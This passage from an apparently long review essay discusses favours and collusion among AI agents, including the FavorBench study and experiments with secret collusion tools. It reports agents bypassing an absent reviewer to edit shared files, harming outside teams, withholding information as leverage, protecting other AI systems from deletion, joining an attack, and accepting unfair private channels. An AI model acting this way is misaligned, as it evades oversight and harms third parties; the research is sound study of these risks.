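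Butler and Egerstedt applied the rule to simulated robots, each moving across a flat surface towards its own destination. Robots that come close push each other away, so each one's movements affect its neighbours' progress. At every moment, a robot calculates its preferred movement and adjusts it if its own loss would exceed the weighted benefit to all the neighbours it affects.

In one simulation, two robots had to swap places. Without the rule, they met head-on and got stuck because each one's push cancelled the other's forward movement. With the rule and equally important tasks, they moved round each other. When the blue robot's task was less important than the red one's, the blue robot backed away from its destination until they could pass, then took the longer detour.

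In another simulation, with eight robots, the blue robot had an importance of 1,000,000, the orange one 1,000 and the other six 1 each. All seven other robots changed course to keep out of the blue robot's way. Butler and Egerstedt also proved that if every robot follows the rule and all effects run in both directions, the weighted total moves towards the goal even when some robots move away from their own goals. The proof works because each robot's effect on another appears twice, once as received and once, with the opposite sign, as given, so these terms cancel in the sum of all the robots' conditions.

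The simulations illustrate the rule but don't measure how much time it saves compared with other ways of avoiding collisions. The rule also considers only the immediate effect of a movement, and its decisions depend on the weights. With an r of 1,000,000, a robot would accept a loss of 2 to give blue a gain of just over two millionths. That is sensible if blue is carrying a patient to hospital, but seriously harmful if someone meant to enter 1,000.

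Later work extends the rule to other sacrifices. In *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents may accept extra danger to protect neighbours with more critical tasks. *Learning Altruistic Collaboration in Heterogeneous Multi-Team Systems* (2026) uses the rule to decide which robots one team should give another.

### Raising the cost of help

A robot's designer can look up its r, but an outside observer sees only that one agent helps another, not whether the helper values the recipient's success or wants something else. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) compares this to judging a charity volunteer who may be there only to impress a date. One can test the volunteer's motive by sending the date to work elsewhere, or by making the shifts longer, and seeing whether the volunteer still turns up.

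Mao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, tried the second method in a small simulated world. A tall agent could pick fruit from trees and shrubs and eat any of it, but could not tell red fruit from yellow. A short agent could eat only yellow fruit, could reach only shrubs, and succeeded in 30% of its attempts to pick fruit. The researchers counted it as help when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

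The tall agent could live on red fruit alone. To help, it had to cross a desert between the red fruit and the yellow, where it found nothing to eat. The desert was 0 to 15 units wide during training and up to 20 in the tests, so helping could also mean going without food for longer than it ever had in training.

Three tall agents differed in how much they disliked being better off than their partner. Each lost a fraction β of the amount by which its recent reward exceeded the short agent's. If the tall agent's recent reward was 10 and the short agent's was 4, a tall agent with a β of 0.5 lost 3. As the desert grew and helping became harder, the agent with a β of 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with 0.5, and the agent with 0.25 gave no help.

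This ordering is expected if β works like r, although the two are not the same. The penalty disappears once the short agent has caught up, and the tall agent could also reduce it by eating less. An agent that keeps crossing the desert may be devoted to its partner or may just be bad at adapting to costs. To tell these apart, Mao and colleagues require the agent to remain sensitive to cost when nobody needs help, but they had not run that test, and they drew no conclusion about the agents' morality. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, so the result does not indicate how far a current language model will go to help a peer.

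An experimenter can measure how much an agent values its partner by raising the sacrifice that helping requires until the agent stops, but only if the agent expects nothing in return. Suppose helping gives the partner 5 points. An agent that values its partner's points half as much as its own stops helping when it must give up more than 2.5 points. A selfish agent with a 0.8 chance of meeting the same partner again can find it worthwhile to give up as many as 4, so it may look like the more devoted of the two. The experimenter has to remove that expected return, in this case by ruling out another meeting.

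### Agents with different principals

The shared-objective view works best when one designer or owner sets the goals. Butler and Egerstedt assume that someone has already specified how important each task is. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026), which also applies Hamilton's rule, focuses on fully cooperative systems. By contrast, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe in *You Only Align Once* a setting where companies, laboratories and individual developers deploy agents with differing objectives, and no central authority controls them all.

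If A works for one airline and B for its rival, A may have no reason to give B's success any weight. Even if A is willing to, it has to find out how important B's task is, and B has a motive to exaggerate. If r is the ratio of the importance of B's task to that of A's, B can double what A will give up to help by claiming that its task is twice as important as it is.

One reply is that agents need to share only the task at hand. Two automated secretaries may serve owners who disagree about nearly everything, but if both owners want to meet, the secretaries share the goal of arranging a meeting. Each can tell the other about a cancelled train without caring whether the other's owner prospers. Principals can also create a common goal by agreeing on one or by rewarding their agents for help. This reply answers the objection for joint projects, but it gives an agent no reason to help with a part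 of another agent's work in which its own principal has no interest.

Hsing and colleagues suggest another possibility, that one agent may persuade others to pursue a common good. They used a prisoner's dilemma between two teams, each with five language-model agents that discussed every move and then voted. Each team gained 3 points if both cooperated and lost 3 if both defected. If only one defected, it took 6 points from the other. The stakes were higher in three of the ten rounds. Hsing and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3-14B, on arguments for cooperation that a larger model had written. In scenarios not used in training, teams of five untrained copies cooperated in 24.8% of rounds, and teams with one trained copy and four untrained ones cooperated in 62.2%. When the trained copy could announce its vote but give no reasons, cooperation fell to 38%, so its arguments seem to account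 for most of the increase.

This is encouraging, but both teams already stood to gain from cooperating. The trained agent helped its team-mates act on that shared interest, and its task would have been harder without one. A second experiment raises doubt about whether such training serves the principal. Hsing and colleagues instructed 100 trained agents in a simulated economy to exploit the others, and gave 100 untrained agents the same instructions. The trained agents completed 91.5% of their trades, against 21.6% for the untrained ones, and far more of them survived. The group did better because its members followed their instructions less faithfully, which a principal who had written those instructions might not have wanted.

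### Outsiders in the calculation

An agent can value B's success without giving any weight to C's. Suppose A values B's gains as highly as its own, with r = 1. Moving B's job up the queue is then worth 5 − 2 = 3 to A, whether C loses nothing or misses a deadline and loses 10. Concern for a partner may even leave outsiders worse off. Johnsen and Kvaløy suggested that their students came to care more about partners who cooperated with them in ways that harmed the public. An agent with a high r also doesn't need help in return, so it may keep helping B in ways that harm C even if it will never deal with B again.

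The obvious remedy is to count the effect on C as well. Butler and Egerstedt's condition already adds up the effects on every neighbour whose progress the agent influences, and harm to a neighbour counts as a negative benefit. If C's losses are weighted by s, A should help only when 5 − 10s > 2, so it should refuse once s reaches 0.3. In the earlier example, all three agents worked for one company. If their shared objective is the company's success, C's loss counts in full and the favour has a net value of −7. A and B go wrong only if their goal is the success of their own two teams.

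That remedy requires A to know that C exists and roughly what C could lose. It is harder to apply when C is a customer or a rival firm, because C may have no say in how much its losses count. A principal could instead limit the harm that a favour may do to an outsider, however much the pair would gain. A limit of 0 would make A refuse even when C loses 1 and the three together gain 2. A limit of 1 would allow that favour and prevent the missed deadline, but somebody still has to choose the limit and estimate C's loss.

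## What language-model agents do when a peer is blocked

In the last two sections, an agent weighed what it would give up to do a favour against either what it might get back or how much the favour would help a shared goal. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tests whether language-model agents help when a favour would bring neither benefit. Its experiment, FavorBench, also includes outsiders that a careless favour can harm.

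### The FavorBench experiment

FavorBench has two agents, A and B, work on the shared code of a simulated company. A owns a settings file that B needs changed, and C stands for three other teams whose services may depend on that file. No agents work for those teams, so they can't object. B can't edit the file and is supposed to send the change to a reviewer, a scripted program that approves a change only if it doesn't harm C. A can edit the file directly.

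Each run has twelve tasks. The reviewer handles requests during the first two and then stops. From then on, B can almost never finish without A's help, while A's own task needs only A's files. Each agent is told to earn as many points as it can and gets 10 for every hidden test its own work passes, so A earns nothing by helping B. B can't repay A later either, because the agents keep the same roles throughout a run and A never needs anything from B. Nobody tells either agent to help the other or to bypass the reviewer.

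The agents share a message channel. B's requests to the reviewer appear there, with the proposed change and the name of the file's owner, so A can see what B needs even if B never asks A for it.

Choudhury and colleagues define a *favour* from agent A to agent B by what A changes. Let T_A be the set of files and settings A has to change for its own task, T_B the set B's task requires, and W the set A actually changes. The change is a favour to B if nobody has reviewed it and W contains something in T_B but not in T_A. It may differ from the change B proposed, as long as it meets the same need. Offers, promises and failed edits don't count. A favour is *solicited* if B asked A directly, *volunteered* if A acted on a request B had addressed to someone else, and *spontaneous* if no request had reached A.

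A favour is harmful if it lowers the score of anyone other than the recipient. An opportunity to do a favour is *benign* if every possible favour would be harmless, *avoidable* if A could choose between a harmless favour and a harmful one, and *conflicting* if every possible favour would be harmful. Suppose B's service needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time and a shared setting limits it to 100. If no other service uses the setting, A can raise it, and the opportunity is benign. If C's services use it too, raising it may break them, but A can add a separate limit for B, so the opportunity is avoidable. In the earlier example of the computing queue, the opportunity was conflicting whenever C had a job waiting, because any way of moving B's job to the front would have delayed C's.

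Half of the ten tasks without a reviewer are *traps*, in which the obvious change breaks at least one of C's services and a more careful change does not. The other half look the same to A and B, but C doesn't depend on the setting. FavorBench has no conflicting opportunities, so it tests how careful agents are when they help, not whether they would help B if C had to lose. Agents can find the danger only by reading the code, because the tests they can run still pass after a harmful change and nobody tells them afterwards what happened to C.

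### How often the agents helped

Choudhury and colleagues tested four models, each working with a copy of itself, in a total of 400 runs. Helpers did at least one favour in 58.8% of the runs and in 46.9% of the tasks without a reviewer. They volunteered 52.2% of these favours and did the rest after a direct request. On the trap tasks, 43.7% of favours harmed C.

Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is for cases where the reviewer had approved two harmless changes in the opening tasks. The second is for cases where the opening tasks were traps and the reviewer had rejected any harmful changes.

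| Model | Tasks with a favour | Favours that A volunteered | Trap favours that harmed C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 70.2 / 67.2 | 45.0 / 62.2 | 49.7 / 25.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.4 / 41.8 | 89.4 / 80.9 | 70.3 / 52.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 43.2 / 34.0 | 28.2 / 24.7 | 75.2 / 42.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0 / 29.2 | 22.1 / 26.0 | 0.0 / 1.4 |

Claude helped least often and did almost no harm when it helped, because it usually found the careful change. Its results show that an agent could discover the danger to C from the code. The other three models often missed that danger, but they did better after seeing the reviewer reject a harmful change, which suggests that much of the harm came from not paying attention to C.

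Claude's lower rate of favours came from inaction rather than refusal. In more than a third of tasks, A endorsed B's proposal in words but didn't edit the file, and in about three in ten it did nothing. Explicit refusals made up less than 4% of responses for every model. A language model classified the responses by reading the messages and edits. When two of the researchers labelled 50 tasks by hand, its labels matched theirs on A's response in 98% of cases and on the type of favour in 92%.

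It is less clear that the agents knew they were doing anything wrong. Their instructions explained how to request a change to somebody else's file, but didn't forbid an owner from editing its own file for a colleague. A new employee with the same instructions might well have thought this was allowed. The agents also didn't seem to want to avoid the reviewer. In a smaller comparison with GPT-6-Luna, favours fell from 54% of tasks to none when the reviewer stayed available throughout, and B's success rate rose from 54% to 93%.

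### The same test on real software

The companies in FavorBench are artificial, so Choudhury and colleagues repeated the test on real open-source projects, using coding tasks from *CooperBench* (2026). *CooperBench* had found that agents working together performed much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. In each project, A owned one important file, B had to add a feature that required changing it, and the maintainers who should have approved the change were unavailable.

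Each model did at least one favour in 95% of its runs. Favours occurred in 46.5% of tasks for DeepSeek, 56.0% for GPT-6-Luna, 87.5% for Gemini and 89.0% for Claude. About 84% of the favours followed a direct request. This version had no C, so it doesn't show how much harm such favours do in real projects. Favours also didn't always get B's work done. They occurred in 69.8% of tasks overall, but B's feature passed its tests in only 48.9%.

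Claude did the fewest favours in FavorBench but the most here. B asked A directly more often, in 87% of tasks compared with about 55%, and A could approve B's finished change with a single action instead of editing the file. Either difference might explain the increase. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) reported that models divide into egoistic and altruistic types, and that this division held when the prompts varied. Claude's results suggest that a model's type may not carry over from one workplace to another.

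### Whether the agents calculate

A's behaviour doesn't look like an attempt to earn repayment, though A may have hoped for it, since nobody told it that B would never be able to help. In a later set of runs with GPT-6-Luna, 65% of helpers did a favour in the first task after the reviewer stopped, and between 85% and 95% did so from the fourth such task on. By then most had already helped several times and received nothing. Under Sen's rule for delivery agents, each unreturned favour would have made the next one less likely.

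Memory made little difference either, at least for two of the three models that Choudhury and colleagues tested without it. When the agents in the real projects forgot each task before starting the next, and so couldn't track who owed them favours, GPT-6-Luna did favours in 61% of tasks, compared with 56% with memory, and DeepSeek in 45%, compared with 46.5%. Only Gemini helped much more with memory, in 87.5% of tasks compared with 71% without it.

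Choudhury and colleagues then reduced the number of turns A had for each task, so that helping B would use a larger share of them. A turn is one response from the model, however many tools it uses. With the usual 15 turns, GPT-6-Luna did favours in 86% of tasks. With eight turns it did them in 43%, and with four it did none, although it still completed 98% of its own tasks. When the researchers kept the four-turn limit but told A to finish its own task and always attempt the change B had requested, it did favours in 87% of tasks.

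The agents were therefore sensitive to cost, and they put their own work first. In the earlier rule, r × b > c, the benefit b to B stayed the same while the cost c to A rose, and A stopped helping. A may not have calculated any of this, since an agent that did its own job first and then helped with any turns left over would behave the same way. If A did estimate the cost, it seems to have overestimated it, because four turns were usually enough for a favour.

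Besides changing A's willingness, the instruction to help also told A to look for requests in the channel, including those addressed to the reviewer, and that it could do both jobs in one response. The turn limit came with a reminder before every response, which may have drawn A's attention to its own work. The starting figure also depended on which line of a failed test's output the researchers showed the model. On the same tasks, GPT-6-Luna did favours in 65% of cases when it was shown the last line, and in 86% when it was shown the line that described the error.

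Some of the drop may occur because helpers don't notice the need. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, gave models workplace tasks in which a colleague needed something but nobody asked for it. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave had an order for £18,640 planned for that day. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the announcement four times and protected only its own orders. In a closer study of six models, the models acted in 73 of the 76 runs in which they noticed the need. They failed to act in 91 runs, and in 88 of those they had never noticed it. Three of the six models took the initiative in 92% of tests on quiet days but only 72% on busy ones, when they had work of their own and routine messages kept arriving. A helper with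 four turns may similarly miss what B needs, without deciding against helping.

Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-6-Luna took the initiative in only 8% of tests and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 55%, the reverse of their order in FavorBench. This may be because GPT-6-Luna readily responds to needs it sees but seldom looks for them, and in FavorBench B's requests were already in the channel. Different reasoning settings may also have contributed, since Wu and colleagues used the lightest setting for each model and FavorBench used high effort where available.

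### Habit, imitation or low cost

When A has plenty of turns, it gives up almost nothing by doing a favour in FavorBench. That may not be enough to explain why it helps, because agents don't always help even when they would lose little. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model exchange pieces of information that they needed for their tasks. An agent gave up nothing by sending a piece and kept its own copy. All the agents had instructions to cooperate and maximise the group's revenue.

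When the system automatically requested every piece of information the agents needed, copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 15% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the system answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks. In its private reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to trade, and 39% of its recorded thoughts included plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini's. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

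These models are older than the ones in FavorBench, but they show that an agent may refuse to do a favour even when it has been told to help and would lose nothing by it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in economic games, where OpenAI's o1, which reasons explicitly before answering, cooperated less than GPT-4o. But explicit reasoning alone doesn't stop an agent from helping, since all four models in FavorBench reasoned before they acted.

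In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents divide ten points between a member of their own group and a member of another, where the groups differed only in name. When the agents could keep nothing for themselves, twelve of fifteen OpenAI models strongly favoured their own group. Once they could keep points, the median gap between the two recipients fell from about 6 points to about 2. This suggests that how an agent divides points it can't keep is a poor guide to what it would give up.

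Chen also showed that agents copy what they have seen. After ten rounds of play in which groups had favoured their own members, most models favoured their own group too, even when they had to give up points. The favouritism almost disappeared when a scripted history showed the group treating everyone equally, and agents favoured outsiders when the history showed the group doing so. Something similar may happen in FavorBench. After harmless opening tasks, 64% of DeepSeek's runs contained a favour, and within those runs favours occurred in about 94% of tasks. One favour may have led to the rest, although differences between the simulated companies could also explain the clustering. The runs without memory show that agents also do favours without an earlier example.

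Another explanation is that companies train their models to be useful to whoever is asking, so a model may respond to a peer's message much as it would to a user's. Training can change how much a model gives. *Social Priors* (2026) compared models after prosocial and antisocial training in a trust game, where a player decides how much money to send to someone who may send some back. OLMo, an open model, originally sent an unfamiliar person $2.30. It sent $3.40 after prosocial training and $1.10 after antisocial training. The prosocial version expected slightly less in return than the antisocial version, $12.60 against $13.20, so an expectation of greater repayment doesn't explain why it sent more.

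The agents may instead be imitating people, whose writing makes up most of their training data. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that AI agents sometimes acted to keep other AI systems from being deleted, even when this conflicted with their assigned task (Axios, *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders*). John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios he wasn't surprised, because models learn from human data and people are protective by default. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, said the team was describing an outcome and had never claimed the models had a genuine motive to protect their peers.

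Imitation and training are hard to separate, because training starts from a model that has already learned to predict human writing. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predicted people's decisions before and after the models were trained to follow people's preferences. On more than 10,000 decisions from bargaining and other multi-round games, the earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The later version usually did better in single-round games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training moves models towards conduct that people approve of and away from what people actually do, which includes bluffing and retaliating.

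A helper that keeps doing favours for a peer that never returns them seems closer to the approved conduct. This somewhat supports the habit explanation over plain imitation, but only indirectly, because Shapira and colleagues studied how well models predict people, not how models treat one another. Running FavorBench on the same model before and after that training would be a better test. For now, a trained habit of answering visible requests fits the results best. On this explanation, agents help only when it requires little of them, but that is not why they help.

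The tendency also appears outside laboratory tasks about settings files. Wu and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI agents that joined an attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. METR attributed their participation partly to "a general inclination to help their 'peers'".

### Limiting requests or limiting help

If agents help out of habit, telling them how to ask for help may achieve less than telling them when to give it. Choudhury and colleagues compared several such changes, testing each in 20 runs with GPT-6-Luna.

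| Change | Tasks with a favour | Trap favours that harmed C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| Agents may ask only the reviewer for changes | 61.0% | 44.4% |
| Private messages replace the shared channel | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Agents may change only what their own task needs | 0% | no favours |

Under the rule about requests, B never asked A directly, but A still saw B's requests to the reviewer in the channel and acted on them in 61% of tasks. The harm to C did not decrease. When messages were private, A volunteered no favours because it could no longer see B's requests to the reviewer. The remaining 20% followed direct requests.

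Only the limit on what agents could change stopped favours altogether. This instruction barred them from making, approving or agreeing to any change that their own task didn't need, even if another engineer asked. A completed all its own tasks, and B completed none. The result also supports the suspicion that the original instructions were unclear, because the agents stopped helping once told not to. However, they had nothing to lose by obeying, unlike agents that earn points by breaking a rule together.

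Another set of runs tested ways to reduce the harm while leaving agents free to help. Every task in these runs was a trap. In one version, everyone in the channel lost 10 points for each of C's tests that failed, much as Pigou's tax makes a polluter pay. In two others, the agents received a report before the next task showing which of C's tests had failed and which changed files were responsible. In one of these two, the report also identified the exact item that had caused the failure. The last column can be worked out from the other two.

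| Change | Tasks with a favour | Favours that harmed C | Tasks with a harmless favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 53.5% |
| Report of failures | 82.5% | 25.5% | 61.5% |
| Report with the exact cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 69.0% |

Harm to C fell from 34% of tasks to 17% with the penalty and 18% with the detailed report. Unlike the penalty, the report did not make A more reluctant to help. In one task with the penalty, A agreed that B should keep its logs for longer under a separate setting, which would have harmed nobody, but left the change to the absent reviewer. Without the penalty, A had made the same change safely.

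The penalty was also partly feedback, since agents saw a record of the points they had lost. Both reports came after the damage. FavorBench resets the code between tasks, so C starts fresh each time, but in a working company C's services would already have failed.

### Allowing only harmless help

The limit that stopped all favours is a version of what Choudhury and colleagues call a *task-scope law*, under which A may make a change directly only if everything in W is also in T_A. This protects C from careless favours but also prevents harmless ones. How much that matters depends on how often the reviewer is away. When the reviewer was always available, B succeeded in 93% of tasks without a single favour, so the rule would have made little difference to B. During a long absence, though, B could get neither a review nor a favour.

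Choudhury and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a *guarded* alternative that would also let A make changes outside its own task if a check certified them as safe. They call the check *sound* if it never certifies a change that lowers the score of anyone except possibly the recipient. They prove that, with a sound check, no change under this rule would harm anyone but possibly the recipient, provided that the reviewer approves only harmless changes and that work within an agent's own task harms nobody. Under the guarded rule, company policy would allow such help, so it would no longer bypass the workflow.

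Such a check is hard to find. One that never certified anything would be sound, but it would turn the guarded rule back into the strict one. Ordinary software tests wouldn't be enough, because in FavorBench the tests that agents could run still passed after harmful changes. C's own tests would have caught the harm, but only because FavorBench uses them to define harm. Real teams seldom have tests for everything that matters to them, and a reviewer may also be looking for something else, such as a security risk that has not yet harmed anyone.

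The guarded rule would prevent harm to outsiders, which might appeal to someone who thinks that collusion consists in such harm, but it would also stop A from lowering its own score to help B. If a favour lowered A's score by 2 and raised B's by 5, the check could not certify it, even if C lost nothing, so the rule would forbid the kind of help that the donation game describes.

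## Collusion as joint gain at an outsider's expense

People object to collusion because somebody loses by it. If two bakers fix the price of bread, their customers pay too much, whether the bakers agreed on the price over dinner or their pricing software arrived at it without their knowledge. Colleagues who plan another colleague's surprise birthday party agree in secret, but nobody would accuse them of collusion, because nobody is worse off.

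A definition based on the victim also suits software agents. Investigators may not be able to establish what two agents intended or have a full record of their messages, but they can often measure what C lost. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that people commonly think collusion involves: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. It explains that *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) kept only the last, because the harm occurs with or without the other two.

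### Groups that change course together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice, but a group might still gain by changing their choices together. Suppose A and B can each switch on a program that trades their places in the computing queue. The program works only if both use it, and an agent that switches it on alone wastes 1 unit of time. If both use it, each gains 3, while C, which has no choice to make, misses a deadline and loses 10. Each cell lists the payoffs of A, B and C in that order.

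| | B stays out | B uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays out** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0 |
| **A uses the program** | −1, 0, 0 | 3, 3, −10 |

Both agents staying out is a Nash equilibrium, since either would lose 1 by using the program alone. An auditor who tested one agent at a time would find no incentive to use the program, but A and B can gain 3 each by using it together.

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter concept, *strong equilibrium*, in which no coalition can make all its members better off by changing their choices together while everyone else's choices stay the same. The outcome in which both agents stay out fails this test. The outcome in which both use the program passes, because A and B would lose by leaving, separately or together. C would like them to stop, but any coalition that C joined to stop them would make A or B worse off. An outcome can therefore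 be a strong equilibrium even when an outsider objects to it.

Aumann's test counts every joint gain, even one that the members would immediately undo. As a result, the donation game has no strong equilibrium. Mutual refusal isn't one because A and B would both do better by helping each other. Mutual help isn't one either, since either could get 5 instead of 3 by refusing while the other helps.

Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston addressed this in 1987 with *coalition-proof equilibrium*. It considers only joint changes that would last, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would gain by breaking away. Mutual refusal in the donation game is coalition-proof, because a promise to help would not last. Both agents leaving the queue program off is not coalition-proof, because once both have switched it on, neither gains by switching it off. An auditor should therefore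 worry more about a pair of agents that can hold each other to a promise. But neither concept takes C into account.

### A definition with victims in it

Foxabbott and colleagues' definition applies to a *partially observable stochastic game*, a general model of agents that interact over time. At each step, every agent sees part of the situation and acts, the situation changes, partly by chance, and each agent receives a reward. A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing what to do given what it has seen, and a *joint policy* π contains one policy for each agent. Its value to agent k is the total reward that k can expect,

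U^k(π) = E[r₀^k + γr₁^k + γ²r₂^k + …],

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards, much as the continuation probability w did in the repeated game.

Let K be the set of colluders and V the set of victims. As Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, set out the definition, a joint policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to a baseline π if

- K has at least two members, V has at least one, and no agent belongs to both;
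- U^j(π′) > U^j(π) for every colluder j in K;
- U^i(π′) < U^i(π) for every victim i in V.

In words, at least two agents do better than they would have under the baseline, and at least one other agent does worse. The joint policy is *strongly collusive* if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria.

The single favour in the running example is not collusive under this definition because A ends up 2 worse off, no matter how much C loses. The harmful favours in FavorBench don't meet the definition either, since they did not raise A's score. Now suppose that B pays A 3 to move B's job up the queue.

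| C's loss | A | B | C | All three | Weakly collusive? | Does the total fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +2 | 0 | +3 | No | No |
| Small | +1 | +2 | −1 | +2 | Yes | No |
| Large | +1 | +2 | −10 | −7 | Yes | Yes |

If B could keep its 3 after A had helped, the arrangement would not be a Nash equilibrium, so it would be only weakly collusive. It could become strongly collusive if A and B instead traded favours in every round, and each stopped for good once the other refused. Never helping is an equilibrium for any w, and trading favours is one when w is at least 0.4. The trade is therefore strongly collusive at a w of 0.75 but only weakly collusive at 0.2. Strong collusion can last, but it does not necessarily do the most damage, since each favour harms C by the same amount in both cases.

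The middle row is harder to classify because C is harmed even though the three agents together are 2 better off. Under a test based on total welfare, only the last row would count as collusion. *Colosseum* (2026) uses this kind of test for agents with a common task, measuring collusion by how far the group falls short of the best joint result.

There is a good argument for using the total. Almost any joint project inconveniences somebody, and a company that employs all three agents would prefer the net gain of 2. But C never agreed to the delay, and B could give C 1 and still be 1 ahead, in which case C would not be a victim. If C lost 10, the pair's combined gain of 3 would not cover the loss. In effect, the total-welfare test depends on whether A and B *could* compensate C, while the victim test depends on whether C is actually left worse off. C has a fair complaint when they could compensate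 it and don't, though "collusion" may be a strong word for a short delay.

### Two games with secret tools

Zeng and Rudzicz applied the definition to language-model agents in two four-player games. They offered one agent a secret tool, either a private message channel or a set of strategic hints. As with the queue program, the tool worked only if a partner also accepted it. They told the agent that the tool was unfair to the other players, but ten of the twelve models tested accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Four small open models then played the games with and without the tools, and play without them served as the baseline π.

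In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge risks elimination. Once two partners had the private channel, their rate of challenges fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, because they let each other's bluffs pass. In Zeng and Rudzicz's comparison, the partners' scores rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06.

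This meets the definition of weak collusion. But the partners gained far more points than the others lost, so the rigged game would be an improvement on the fair one under a test based on total points. Few people would accept that conclusion about a card game whose players agreed to compete under the same rules, and this supports the victim test.

The second game, *Cleanup*, is a problem for the definition. Players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. They can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

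| Tool | Colluders' average score, before and after | Victims' average score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | 6.79 → 5.87 | 5.54 → 0.32 |
| Strategic hints | 6.35 → 6.61 | 6.19 → 0.06 |

The victims lost nearly everything, but neither change in the colluders' scores was statistically significant, and the colluders may even have done worse with private messages. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that the colluders did gain, because their cumulative scores over a run rose above the baseline. That is hard to reconcile with the averages, and the definition requires every colluder to gain. Under this definition, two agents that wrecked a third's work and gained nothing would not be colluding, which is a strange result if the reason for adopting it was concern for the victim.

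Zeng and Rudzicz tested only for weak collusion. Language models don't necessarily play Nash equilibria, and checking whether the tested models did would have required a separate analysis.

### Changing the game

If collusion is a property of how a game turns out, a designer can try to prevent it by changing the game. According to Hammond and colleagues, Foxabbott and colleagues' framework lets a designer change what agents can do, what they observe and what rewards they receive. Foxabbott and colleagues report theoretical and experimental evidence that three interventions were effective. Hammond and colleagues point out that this is a small number and that the interventions were studied in toy games. Hammond worked on both papers.

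In the queue program, for example, a designer could remove the harmful outcome by stopping agents from reordering the queue. Hiding who owns each waiting job might prevent A and B from finding each other, but it would also prevent trades on days when C had no job waiting. If A and B had to pay for C's loss, as under Pigou's tax, they would do better not to trade.

The rewards can also be changed so that agents gain by reporting collusion. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this and also penalises the participants that informers identify. In the queue example, any reward above 3 would make A better off reporting B than continuing to trade places, so their arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues tested the method in simulated and physical environments and report performance comparable to that of a system without collusion. Someone still has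 to decide whether each report describes collusion or ordinary teamwork.

### Harm compared with what?

Suppose two bakers start sharing an oven. Their costs fall, they cut their prices, and a third baker loses customers. Both partners gain and the third loses, so sharing the oven is weakly collusive relative to baking separately. Yet nobody has done anything wrong, and people who buy bread are better off.

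A defender of the definition can reply that it only compares one joint policy with another. If π already includes every legitimate way of competing, the third baker has no claim to customers who left for cheaper bread, and sharing an oven does no harm relative to π. This reply is reasonable, but it requires someone to decide what counts as legitimate before applying the definition, and much of the disagreement about collusion will be about that choice.

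Whether the players' cooperation in Johnsen and Kvaløy's experiment harmed the student organisation depends on the baseline. The organisation ended up with 50 units less than it would have had under mutual defection, but no less than if the two students had never played.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses a Nash equilibrium as the baseline. Under its definition, an outcome is collusive if the agents earn more than they would at the baseline, a third party does worse, and the agents deter one another from deviating by threatening to retaliate. The bakers are not colluding by this definition if each of them gains from sharing an oven without any threats. But a game can have several Nash equilibria. The queue program has one where C loses nothing and another where C loses 10, and if an investigator used the second as the baseline, a loss of 10 would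 not count as harm to C.

Zeng and Rudzicz avoided the difficulty by running the same game without the secret tools. That baseline is convincing in a laboratory, but a company usually can't repeat a past month without the arrangement it suspects. A designer can also fix a baseline in advance. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025), which deals with parties that train a model together without pooling their data, classifies a coalition's effects as benign or harmful by comparing participation with a stated baseline, so it allows for coalitions that do good.

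Law and custom provide another baseline. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) describes collusion among firms as practices such as fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up markets. Two bakers who share an oven do none of these things. This baseline seems closest to how people ordinarily judge such cases, and it explains why losing to a better competitor differs from being cheated. Its weakness is that agents may find ways to harm outsiders that no rule yet covers.

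### Unknown aims and unnoticed harm

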